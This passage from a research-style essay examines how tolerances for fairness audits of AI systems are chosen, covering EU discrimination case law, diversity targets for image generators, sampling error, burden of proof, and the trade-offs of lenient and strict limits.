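A tolerance for disparities is harder to set than a pass mark for accuracy in one respect. The provider of a melanoma system can compare its accuracy with that of dermatologists. The provider of a hiring tool could compare the tool's disparities with those of human recruiters, but the recruiters may have been discriminating.

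### Disclosure instead of a limit

In a 2024 article on standards under the Act, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a way around the legitimacy problem. Standards bodies would require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum rules for testing, documentation and public reporting, rather than decide what fairness requires or seek a consensus on it. People closer to each use of AI, who have a better claim to decide what fairness requires, could then judge the results.

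Under such a standard, the provider of a hiring tool might have to publish selection rates and error rates for every group, including combined groups such as Black women, without having to keep them within a limit. In his guide, Mittelstadt similarly advises equality bodies to make sure that providers search for disparities across many groups and with several metrics, and not to look for one set of tests that suits every system.

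One objection to this proposal is that the provider still decides whether its system is good enough to sell, and its tolerance stands until someone with the power to intervene disagrees. But because the proposal requires providers to report several metrics, they can't show only the most flattering one.

Researchers found few published audits in New York City, which suggests that disclosure is not enough without enforcement. The EU's equality bodies are in a stronger position because they can demand documents that a company has not published. They would still have to decide which disparities to challenge, and would turn to discrimination law to do so.

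### How EU courts judge a disparity

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. This occurs when a rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Claimants can use statistics to establish the disadvantage and shift the burden of proof to the other side, but the courts have no fixed threshold. Mittelstadt lists phrases they have used instead, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women", and thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to turn these into numbers.

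The Seymour-Smith case shows how judges work without one. Two women in the United Kingdom, then an EU member, lost their jobs in 1991. They could not claim unfair dismissal because British law required two years' service, and they argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. An early judgment in the case, *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another*, gives the shares of workers with two years' service in 1985. The second row follows from the first:

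| | Men | Women | Women's share ÷ men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' service or more | 77.4% | 68.9% | 0.89 |
| Less than two years' service | 22.6% | 31.1% | 1.38 |

The women's lawyer wanted the court to compare the people who could not meet the condition, which makes the disparity look much larger. The figures pass the lenient limits used earlier (a ratio of 0.8 and a difference of 10 points) but fail the strict ones (0.9 and 5 points).

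In Britain, the Divisional Court thought the disparity was not large enough, but the Court of Appeal sided with the women, according to the later judgment on the case-law database BAILII. The House of Lords then asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

The Court of Justice (1999) replied that the best approach was to compare the shares of men and women who could and could not meet the condition. The national court had to judge whether the statistics were valid, how large the disparity was and how long it had lasted. The test was whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than of men could qualify (operative part of the ruling, as reproduced by Lexploria). The Court did not say how much smaller the percentage had to be.

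In 2000 a majority of the Lords accepted that the disparity, which had persisted for years, was just large enough to need justifying. But they found that the government had justified the rule, so the women lost. Thompsons' *R v Secretary of State for Employment ex parte Seymour-Smith and Perez*, a note by a law firm that represents trade unions, describes the 1991 figures as borderline. By 1998, 19 women qualified for every 20 men, a ratio of 0.95, and the firm thought this disparity was too small to support a claim.

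An auditor who applied 0.8 to the 1985 figures would have stopped at the first step, although a disparity of about that size later had to be justified in court. But the case doesn't make 0.9 the EU's limit. Judges disagreed about the same evidence, and the outcome depended partly on how long the disparity had lasted, which an audit of one year's data can't show.

The result can also depend on which circumstances a court takes into account. Calegari, in *AI Fairness Compliance* (2025), argues that EU law deliberately avoids numerical thresholds so that judges can consider the context of each case. She recommends comparing groups within relevant categories as well as overall. Suppose the 1,000 people in each group of the first section's example applied for two jobs:

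| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1, selected ÷ applied | 450 ÷ 750 (60%) | 330 ÷ 550 (60%) |
| Job 2, selected ÷ applied | 50 ÷ 250 (20%) | 90 ÷ 450 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 500 ÷ 1,000 (50%) | 420 ÷ 1,000 (42%) |

The 8-point gap disappears when each job is looked at separately, because more people in group B applied for the job that is harder to get. A judge might accept this as an explanation, unless the employer had steered group B towards that job. Calegari's method includes a tolerance, but she doesn't set its value and leaves the verdict to legal experts.

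The US impact ratio limit of 0.8 has no basis in EU discrimination law, which leaves national courts to decide how large a disparity is unacceptable. A provider in the EU can still use 0.8 to decide which results to investigate first, but meeting it is not a defence against a discrimination claim. Following a harmonised standard is not a defence either, because it creates a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's requirements. Discrimination law also binds the deployer, so an employer could have to justify an impact ratio of 0.85 in court even if the hiring tool's provider had followed every standard and documented the ratio.

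## Diversity scores for search results and generated images

An auditor of image search results or generated images first has to decide whom the pictures should represent, and then how far they may differ from that target. This is because a search for pictures of nurses, or a request for an image of a chief executive, involves no applicants to compare and no eligible audience like the one in Meta's settlement.

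In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on image generators and found three kinds of target: equal shares for every group, shares that match real-world statistics, and equally good pictures of every group. Most studies measure the distance to a target but set no acceptable limit. Smith and colleagues call this "target fairness", and use "threshold fairness" for work that also sets a limit. They also found that researchers rarely defend their targets.

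### Thirty women in 100 images

Suppose 100 images of an occupation show 30 women and 70 men, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. The verdict depends on the target:

| Target | Accepted share of women | Distance from target | Verdict on the measured share | Verdict allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (50% women) | 40% to 60% | 20 points | Fail | Fail |
| Workforce (25% women) | 15% to 35% | 5 points | Pass | Insufficient information |

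If the auditor only wants to judge these 100 images, such as one day's search results, 30% is exact. But an auditor of an image generator wants to know what it tends to produce, and the 100 images are only a sample of its output. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points, so the 90% confidence interval runs from about 22.5% to 37.5%.

The whole interval is below 40%, so the failure against an equal split stands. The pass against the workforce is less secure because the interval extends past 35%, and the auditor could not report a pass under the equivalence test described in the first section. Confirming a pass would take about 230 images if the share stayed at 30%.

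The doubt arises only because the tolerance applies in both directions. The images show a higher proportion of women than the workforce has, so an auditor who objected only to showing too few women could pass the generator on the same 100 images.

### Estimating balance without labelling every image

These calculations need a label for each person, which large collections rarely have. Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, proposed DivScore, a method that needs fewer labels. It estimates one group's share minus the other's, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is an equal split. They cite earlier research in which the top 100 Google image results for chief executives in 2019 showed about 11 women and 89 men, a disparity of −0.78. The set with 30 women has a disparity of −0.4.

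The method works as follows:

1. Label a small control set, for example 25 images of women and 25 of men.
2. Use an existing image-recognition network to turn every image into a list of numbers, and measure how similar any two lists are.
3. Calculate the collection's average similarity to the women in the control set, and then to the men.
4. Rescale both averages using the typical similarity within and between the two groups in the control set.
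5. Subtract the men's figure from the women's.

Suppose two images of people of the same gender have an average similarity of 1.5, and two images of people of different genders have an average similarity of 1.1. A collection with 30% women and 70% men would have an average similarity of 1.22 to the women in the control set and 1.38 to the men. These figures are 30% and 70% of the way from 1.1 to 1.5, so the estimated difference between the shares of women and men is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, which is correct.

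Keswani and Celis tested the method on 1,270 portraits of parliamentarians from six countries, using control sets of 50 images to estimate the balance of collections of 500. The estimates for gender were close to the truth. The estimates for skin tone were right on average but varied a lot, because the network barely distinguished the skin-tone groups. Similarity within a group exceeded similarity between groups by about 0.35 for gender but only 0.08 for skin tone.

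Choosing control images that differ most clearly between groups made the estimates steadier, but on average they no longer matched the true disparity. This method could also produce a stereotyped control set, such as one that leaves out transgender people. Keswani and Celis therefore recommend that people check these sets and that auditors publish them.

For the gender test, the mathematical guarantee allows an error of up to 5, which is useless because the disparity can only range from −1 to 1. The reported error in practice was at most 0.5. That is still large for a tight tolerance, because it equals 25 percentage points in the share of women. A collection with 30% women could appear to have anywhere from 5% to 55%, so an audit with a 10-point tolerance could reach the wrong verdict against either target in the table.

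Most of the errors for gender were much smaller than this, and the method can still find severe imbalances. If it estimated −0.78 for a collection, then even with an error of 0.5, the true share of women would be at most 36%, which would fail a test against an equal split. For a single collection, labelling a random sample is simpler, although 50 labels would give a margin of error of about 11 points when the share is 30%. DivScore, however, lets an auditor reuse one control set for many similar collections.

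Keswani and Celis count a collection as diverse when its disparity is 0. They set no tolerance around that value.

### Why a target needs a justification

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. The paper lists three figures that an auditor might use as a target: 33.0% for current US chief executives, 49.8% for the population and 50% for an equal split. With a tolerance of 10 points, every model fails against all three, so the choice of target changes only the size of the failure, whereas in the example with 30 women it determines whether the result is a pass or a fail.

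Their main argument is that a statistic describes a population but does not explain why a model's output should match it. Anyone who uses one as a target has to make and defend four choices:

- what the audit is assessing, and for what use
- whose representation counts
- how much weight each person or group gets
- which data and categories supply the numbers.

Zheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary request naming a job and a country should be judged by how well the results represent the country's residents. They give each resident equal weight, so the target is the make-up of the population, whatever the job. They reject the workforce as a default because its make-up partly reflects unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination, and employment statistics can't separate these from causes that might justify a difference. Someone simulating a workforce or reconstructing a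 historical scene would have a good reason to use the workforce's make-up instead.

An equal split between categories has a different problem, because it gives equal weight to categories instead of people. Suppose a country has three religious groups, with 80%, 15% and 5% of the population. An equal split gives each group a third of the characters. If the statistics office then divides the smallest group into two denominations, each category gets a quarter, so 5% of the population gets half the characters. A population target would give that 5% of the population 5% of the characters however the office draws the categories.

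The case for requiring a justification is stronger than the case for the population as the default. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of public is a premise, and that the intended audience or a language community could be the right one for another use. There is also a reasonable argument for using the workforce as the target. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world, so a population target could mislead a student who uses pictures to learn who does a job. But pictures that match a mostly male workforce could also suggest that the job is not for women, so although the studies show that the choice of target matters, they don't settle which one to use.

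Auditors already use several of these comparisons. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested three image generators with prompts based on places, occupations and surnames, and compared the results with public demographic data. The patterns varied by both prompt type and generator.

### How much the target changes the result

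Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to measure the effect of the target. It contains 51,840 short texts from six language models, covering 12 countries or territories and six jobs, from doctor to cleaner. The main results come from prompts that told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without specifying them. Models may write differently when they aren't asked for these details.

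The benchmark compares race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with national statistics where suitable data exist. Its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The models' average scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. Chance alone would produce at most about 0.03, so the models were far from the population targets.

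The researchers then replaced each population target with an equal split between the same categories and left the texts unchanged. The score for a given combination of country, job, format and characteristic changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. Across tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, changing the target reversed the verdict for 12.8% to 40.0% of the combinations, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

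Those tolerances are looser than they look. The set with 30 women has a divergence of only 0.03 from an equal split, so it would pass at 0.1, as would a set with about 16% women. A set with no women scores 0.31, just outside the loosest limit. Zheng and colleagues used the three values to test sensitivity and did not propose them as pass marks, but an auditor who carried over 0.1 from a percentage-point scale would be applying a much more lenient test.

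The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model passes. In a preliminary test of one model, 68.4% of characters were women when the prompts were in English and 43.2% when they were in Chinese. If the pass mark required a result within 10 percentage points of an equal split, the model would fail in English and pass in Chinese. The main benchmark uses only English.

### Why entropy and category counts can't supply a target

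Some auditors try to avoid choosing a target by measuring variety itself. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs* (Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü, 2025) uses normalised entropy, the diversity score defined in the first section, to compare image generators at different settings. It reports that most default settings were worse than available alternatives when judged on both this score and how well the images matched the prompts. Entropy is useful for such comparisons, but setting a pass mark also requires a reason to prefer one mix of people to another.

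The set with 30 women and 70 men has an entropy score of 0.88. A set with 70 women and 30 men gets the same score, although one may be much closer to the workforce's gender split. If women make up 25% of the workforce, a set that matches it exactly scores 0.81. An auditor who required 0.85 would reject that set and accept the one with 30 women, which is off by 5 percentage points.

Entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares, so an auditor who uses it as a pass mark adopts an equal split as the target without defending that choice. Counting categories is an even weaker test, since a set of 100 images showing one woman and 99 men includes both groups. Zheng and colleagues accept both measures as descriptions of concentration or missing groups. But an auditor cannot use either measure to determine which population the output should represent, what shares are justified or which categories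 to use.

More variety can also be a mistake. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that methods for diversifying generated images often produced implausible results for historical or culturally specific prompts. Those images would still raise an entropy score because they are varied.

### Numerical limits in recent audits

*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of a study that sets a limit. The researchers, all at TikTok, tested nine image generators with 246 prompts and 100 images per prompt. They assumed that every group should have an equal share and called a model biased if a group's share differed from the expected share by more than 20% of that share. They took the 20% from the four-fifths rule and gave no separate reason why it suits images.

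For two genders, this allows 40% to 60% women, the same range as a 10-point tolerance around an equal split. Like Meta's 10% limit, it is more lenient than a real four-fifths ratio. For the five skin-tone groups, each expected to have 20% of the images, it allows only 16% to 24%. With 100 images from a perfectly balanced generator, any given group's share would fall outside that range about 26% of the time.

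Jin and colleagues also applied 0.2 to a combined bias score, which adds up how far each group is from its expected share and divides by the largest possible total. This limit is much looser for skin tone, because a model could pass with one group in just over 4% of the images instead of 20%, as long as the other groups shared the surplus. They used 0.2 a third time when they required at least 80% of images to show the gender or skin tone that a prompt specified.

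The paper's summary reports that most models fail, but in its results table all nine exceed 0.2 for both gender and skin tone. DALL-E 3 had the lowest gender score, 0.360, which in a single set of images would mean 32% or 68% women. These models would therefore also have failed under a somewhat more lenient limit.

University researchers chose the limit in Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They allowed a gap of 10 points from an equal split and gave no reason for that number. The audit looks for the largest gap across a range of settings that control how closely images follow the prompt. It also tests StayFair, a modification designed to reduce such gaps:

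| Prompt | Gap in the standard model | Verdict | Gap with StayFair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 36.7 to 46.8 points | Violated | 16.2 to 26.3 points | Violated |
| Librarian | 40.5 to 50.6 points | Violated | 33.8 to 43.9 points | Violated |
| Scientist | 6.8 to 16.8 points | Inconclusive | 4.1 to 14.2 points | Inconclusive |

A model passes only if its measured gap plus the margin of error is within 10 points. With 1,000 samples per setting, the margin is about 5 points, so the measured gap must be 5 points or less. With 100 samples, the same cautious formula gives a margin of about 16 points, so even a perfectly balanced model could not pass.

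To save time, Rahman and colleagues took the 1,000 samples from a second model that predicts how masculine the people in the generated images will look. The ranges in the table allow for chance but not for errors in those predictions. In tests at settings the second model had not been trained on, its distribution of scores differed from the real one by 0.010 to 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference, which is almost as big as the tolerance, was for the scientist prompt, where the verdict was already in doubt.

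Other limits are even harder to compare. Smith and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5% of US workforce figures. *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how many images in a row can leave out a group. In its example, each of four ethnic groups must appear at least once in every 50 images of business leaders, and the system adds an instruction to the prompt when a group is about to miss that target. A group could meet it by appearing in only 2% of the images.

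Cheng and colleagues use the figure of 50 only as an example and do not defend it. In their tests of two image tools, a limit of about 5 images was enough to cover the longest gap between appearances of either gender in images of successful business leaders. For images of poor people, where women appeared less often, the limit had to be between 13 and 20. A limit of 10 would therefore pass the images of business leaders and fail those of poor people, while a limit of 50 would pass both.

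*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) makes the target an explicit setting that users can inspect and record. Its method adjusts prompts to move the skin tones in generated images towards a declared target, and it brought them closer to an equal distribution in all four generators tested. The paper doesn't claim that any particular target is correct, but when the target is on record, a critic can at least recalculate the result against another one, as in the example with 30 women.

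## What lenient and strict tolerances cost

A lenient tolerance makes an audit more likely to pass a system that harms a group, and a strict one makes it more likely to fail a system whose disparity is acceptable. The first error harms applicants and customers, often without their knowing it. The second harms the company first, because it has to rebuild or withdraw a system that was good enough. The number of people tested and the burden of proof can affect how often these errors happen as much as the tolerance does.

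### How often chance decides the verdict

Suppose a system selects half of each group in the long run, so its true impact ratio is 1. In any one sample the two rates will differ a little, and an auditor who divides the lower by the higher will nearly always get a ratio below 1. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm shows how far below it is likely to be:

SE = √[(1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂p₂)]

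Here p is a group's true selection rate and n is the number of people tested. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.141. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, which is 1.58 standard errors from parity. Chance produces a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, which is 0.75 standard errors from parity, and chance produces a difference at least that large about 46% of the time. Exact binomial calculations give nearly the same figures.

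A strict auditor with 100 people per group would therefore fail a perfectly even-handed system almost half the time. The table adds the 50% and 42% system from the first section, and one with a true ratio of 0.78, which should fail at either limit:

| True selection rates | True ratio | People per group | Chance of failing at 0.8 | Chance of failing at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 100 | 11% | 46% |
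| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1,000 | Near 0% | 2% |
| 50% and 42% | 0.84 | 100 | 38% | 71% |
| 50% and 42% | 0.84 | 1,000 | 16% | 92% |
| 50% and 39% | 0.78 | 100 | 56% | 83% |
| 50% and 39% | 0.78 | 1,000 | 69% | Over 99% |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the system with rates of 50% and 39% passes 44% of the time when the audit samples 100 people per group and 31% of the time when it samples 1,000. Its ratio of 0.78 is so close to the pass mark that an auditor would need to sample nearly 11,000 people per group for the system to fail 95% of the time.

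A strict limit catches it almost every time with 1,000 people per group, but usually fails the system with a ratio of 0.84 as well. Failing that system is an error only if a ratio of 0.84 is acceptable, and more data can't settle whether it is.

Chance affects audit results more when selection rates are low. If a system selects 5% of each group and the auditor tests 1,000 people per group, the ratio of the lower observed selection rate to the higher will fall below a pass mark of 0.8 about 25% of the time and below 0.9 about 59% of the time, even though the system favours neither group.

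### Why audits near the limit end undecided

According to a formula in Huang and Hooker, the sample an auditor needs is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the true disparity and the tolerance, so halving that distance quadruples the sample. Suppose selection rates are near 50%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of confirming that an acceptable system is within it. The auditor needs about 7,700 people per group if the true disparity is 3 points, and about 31,000 per group if it is 4 points.

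Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris measured the problem in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. Each simulated audit could query a model about up to 4,000 people, one at a time, or fewer if the data ran out. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the groups were men and women, and the tolerance was 5 points. These are the results for one type of model over 20 runs on each dataset:

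| Dataset and metric | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdict | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California, true positive rates | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

In the last row, the true gap was 1.5 times the tolerance. Yet in 16 of the 20 runs, the auditor reached no verdict even after testing all 3,362 high earners in the data, because the test treats them as a sample from a larger population. An auditor who cared only about those people would measure a gap of 7.5 points and fail the model.

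Access to the model's raw internal scores cut the average number of queries needed to audit selection rates in California from 2,349 to 708. But that audit compared scores instead of decisions, and the extra access did not help with true positive rates in the Adult data. Wrong verdicts were rare throughout, so being near the limit mainly made audits slower and less likely to reach a verdict. When an audit reaches no verdict, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

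### Who has to prove the case

Keep the tolerance at 0.8 and test 1,000 people per group. An auditor could clear a system only if its 90% confidence interval is entirely above 0.8, so that the company has to prove compliance. The auditor could instead clear it whenever the measured ratio is at least 0.8, or clear it unless the whole interval is below 0.8, so that the regulator has to prove a violation. These are the approximate chances of being cleared:

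| True ratio | Company must prove compliance | Measured ratio alone | Regulator must prove a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.84 | 27% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 0.78 | 2% | 31% | 88% |

With the same tolerance and data, the system that should fail passes 2% of the time under one rule and 88% of the time under another.

The burden of proof can make a lenient tolerance harder to meet than a strict one. With 1,000 people per group and a 50% rate in the favoured group, a company that must prove its gap is under 10 points needs a measured gap below about 6.3. If the regulator must prove that the gap exceeds 5 points, the company fails only when the measured gap is above about 8.7. The first section's system has a measured gap of 8 points, so it would not pass under the 10-point tolerance but would avoid failing under the 5-point one.

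Huang and Hooker put the burden of proof on the company because it controls the system. They add that an ordinary significance test can never confirm that a fair company is fair, since it can only fail to find a disparity. In their protocol, the auditor fixes the metric, the protected group, the legitimate pricing factors, the tolerances and the sample design before looking at data. A fail leads to a search for the variables responsible. A result of "insufficient information" leads to more data or to an escalation procedure agreed in advance.

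Small companies will often be unable to prove that their systems meet the tolerance. With 100 people per group, an audit would almost never prove that the ratio is within 0.8, even if the system treated the groups equally. If the company can't use the system until it has a pass, the rule puts it at a disadvantage for being small. If it can keep using the system indefinitely without one, it has little reason to collect more data.

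Huang and Hooker also tried the protocol on quotes from the 34 Illinois car insurers mentioned earlier. They compared premiums in mostly non-white and mostly white zip codes, after adjusting for local risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to meet both a ratio limit of 0.8, which for prices means charging no more than 1.25 times as much, and a limit of 5% of the average premium. All 34 insurers failed. Their published confidence intervals also show what would have happened under other tolerances:

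| Tolerance | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.8 only | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Ratio of 0.9 only | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Ratio of 0.8 and a 5% gap | 0 | 0 | 34 |

If only the 0.8 tolerance were used, the outcome for eight insurers would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The tolerance matters more here because the estimates are fairly precise, with about 920 zip codes for each insurer. The quotes were all for one type of driver, and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

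### Certifying a violation or screening for one

Tang and colleagues start from the opposite presumption. Their test assumes that the true disparity ε is within the tolerance ε₀ until the data show otherwise:

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀  against  H₁: ε > ε₀

An acceptable system is easiest to mistake for a violation when its disparity is exactly at the tolerance. The certification test is therefore set to wrongly declare a violation for such a system 5% of the time in large samples. For systems with disparities below the tolerance, the error rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. The auditor certifies a violation only if the test's lower bound for the disparity is above the tolerance.

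Their two screening tests are meant for early warnings and use extra evidence when the estimated disparity is clearly above the limit. At their settings, the more sensitive test would flag about 13% of systems exactly at the limit in large samples, and about 5% of those well inside it. They say an alert from these tests should not count as a formal finding of violation.

Their simulations show how much the choice matters when groups are small. They divided 1,000 people into 26 groups, about 38 in each, and set a tolerance of 0.25 on a metric with a standard deviation of 1:

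| True disparity in every group | Result reported | Certification test | More sensitive screening test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Audits that wrongly flagged at least one group | 0% | 30% |
| 0.25, exactly at the limit | Audits that wrongly flagged at least one group | 5% | 90% |
| 0.50 | Violating groups found | 29% | 59% |
| 0.75 | Violating groups found | 91% | 95% |

The certification test missed 71% of groups whose disparity was twice the tolerance. The screening test found twice as many of these groups, but if every group's disparity were exactly at the tolerance, it would almost certainly flag at least one group wrongly. Tang and colleagues did not adjust the screening test for checking many groups at once, though doing so would have reduced its false alarms.

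They also applied the tests to COMPAS, the US reoffending data from the section on India. Among 2,174 defendants the tool rated as higher risk, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants reoffended. By this metric the tool disadvantaged white defendants, because its higher-risk rating was wrong more often for them, though other research has found that the tool tended to give Black defendants higher scores. The certification test put the gap at 2.5 points or more, with 90% confidence, which is a certified violation at a tolerance of 1 point. At a tolerance of 3 points, the test does not certify a violation and neither screening test raises an alert, although the true gap could still be larger than 3 points.

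Some subgroups have larger gaps than the overall figure. For white women under 25, the share who reoffended was at least 15.4 points below the average for everyone with such a rating. The researchers did not adjust that bound for the number of subgroups they examined, so chance may account for part of it.

### The case for leniency

Chance justifies a lenient tolerance only when the sample is small, and the auditor can often solve that by collecting more data. For some groups, there is no more data to collect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates the smallest disparity that a test can detect at each group size. In a simple version of this calculation, a system that rejects half of all applicants would reject every member of a group of four by chance about 6% of the time. A system that rejects 80% of applicants would reject every member of a group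 of 13 about as often. A lenient tolerance reduces false alarms about such small groups, but it also lets systems that harm them pass. It is more honest to report that the evidence is insufficient than to pass the system.

Conflict between fairness criteria is a better argument. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 500 in A and 400 in B are qualified. It selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. It therefore selects 500 people from A, 100 of them unqualified, and 400 from B, 80 of them unqualified. Its false positive rate, the share of unqualified people it selects, is 20% in A (100 of 500) and 13.3% in B (80 of 600).

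No adjustment can make all three measures equal across groups unless the groups have the same share of qualified people or the system makes no mistakes, a result researchers call the impossibility theorem. Every realistic system would therefore fail if the tolerance were zero on all three.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small tolerance removes much of the conflict. In the example, the system could select 20 more unqualified people from B. Of the 420 people it selected there, 76.2% would be qualified, and the false positive rate would be 16.7%. The gaps between the groups would then be 0, 3.8 and 3.3 points, all within a 5-point tolerance. However, the system would meet that tolerance by making more mistakes in B, and the selection rates, which are not among the three measures, would still differ by 8 points.

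For a related trio (the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy), they derived a formula for how much room a tolerance leaves:

share of combinations that work = 4t ÷ d − 4t² ÷ d²

The tolerance, t, is at most half of d, the difference between the groups' shares of qualified people. The combinations are all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates. If d is 20 percentage points, a tolerance of 2 points leaves 36% of these pairs, 5 points leaves 75%, and 10 points leaves all of them.

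Bell and colleagues then looked at real data on exams, loans, diabetes and other subjects, in 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected characteristic. In 29 of them, at least one list of people met all three original criteria within a small margin at the precision they had set. One of the three exceptions was a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome was three times as common among rural students as among urban ones. Their program used everyone's true outcome to choose the lists, so the result proves that suitable lists exist but doesn't show that a developer could train a model to find them.

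Bell and colleagues' work supports some tolerance, but not a very lenient one. In the cases they examined, a tolerance of 5 points was often enough when the groups' underlying rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

Leniency may also protect accuracy, the point on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed, but the evidence is mixed. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) adjusted models' outputs to come close to meeting three fairness criteria at once, including equal selection rates, and reported little loss of performance. But Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms that expect parity requirements invest less in accuracy in the settings where better models would matter most.

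### The case for strictness

A disparity that looks small as a ratio can affect many people. If the favoured group's selection rate is 50%, a tolerance of 0.8 allows a system to select 100 fewer people from every 1,000 in the disadvantaged group than it would at parity. A tolerance of 0.9 reduces that to 50. If a platform screens a million people from the disadvantaged group, a tolerance of 0.8 allows it to select 50,000 fewer of them than a tolerance of 0.9 does.

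Disparities also accumulate. Suppose a job has three screening stages, each with a ratio of 0.9 among the remaining candidates, and the same group is behind each time. Every stage meets the strict limit, but the overall ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73, which fails even the lenient one. With 0.8 at each stage, it would be 0.51. Costs can also build up over time. Huang and Hooker estimated gaps of $34 to $158 a year in Illinois, so a driver who faced the same gap for ten years would pay $340 to $1,580 extra.

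Companies can also tune a model until it just clears the limit. The system with a true ratio of 0.78 has a 31% chance of passing at 0.8 with 1,000 people per group. Testing it on five separate samples and reporting only the best result would raise that chance to 84%. Trying five similar models on one sample would raise it less, because their results would tend to rise and fall together.

Tuning can fail even when the developer is honest. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained models on COMPAS using a standard method and three methods meant to reduce disparities between men and women. All four had larger disparities on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness methods made this increase larger, sometimes doubling it. A model with a disparity of exactly 5 points in training is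 therefore likely to exceed 5 points in use.

The problem is harder to rule out when group sizes are unequal. Other things being equal, Laakom and colleagues' upper limit on the deterioration is about five times as high when 1,000 training records are split 950 to 50 as when they are split evenly.

A stricter tolerance would leave some room for this, but so would a lenient one that the company must prove it meets. A system exactly at the limit has roughly an even chance of passing if the auditor looks only at the measured ratio. If the company has to prove compliance, the chance falls to about 5%, so the company has to aim well inside the limit. The auditor also needs data that the developer has not used for tuning.

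The population can also change after the audit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that an audit at launch can't show whether a model is still fair six months later. Its evidence for this comes from artificial changes to the data, not from systems in use, but a model that only just passed has the least room for its fairness metrics to worsen before it fails.

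*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, because groups can still differ in ways the checklist does not measure. A stricter tolerance on one metric would not reveal those differences.

A strict tolerance would not stop a company from changing the model after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) shows that larger audits reduce the room for such changes but do not remove it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing test cases protects against these changes better than random sampling.

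## Who should fix the number, and when

Whoever sets the pass mark decides whether an audit's mistakes mainly harm the company or the people its AI assesses. The choice could belong to the company, its auditor, an outside reviewer, a standards body, the regulator or the people affected.

The company knows its own system best. It can estimate how much accuracy or profit it would lose by reducing a disparity, and it may be the only party with the data to do so. But it would bear that loss, so it gains from a lenient tolerance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that a provider should not define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. Some developers don't measure fairness at all. In interviews with 26 AI practitioners reported in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in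 the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 described using ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness, and 16 described putting product features first.

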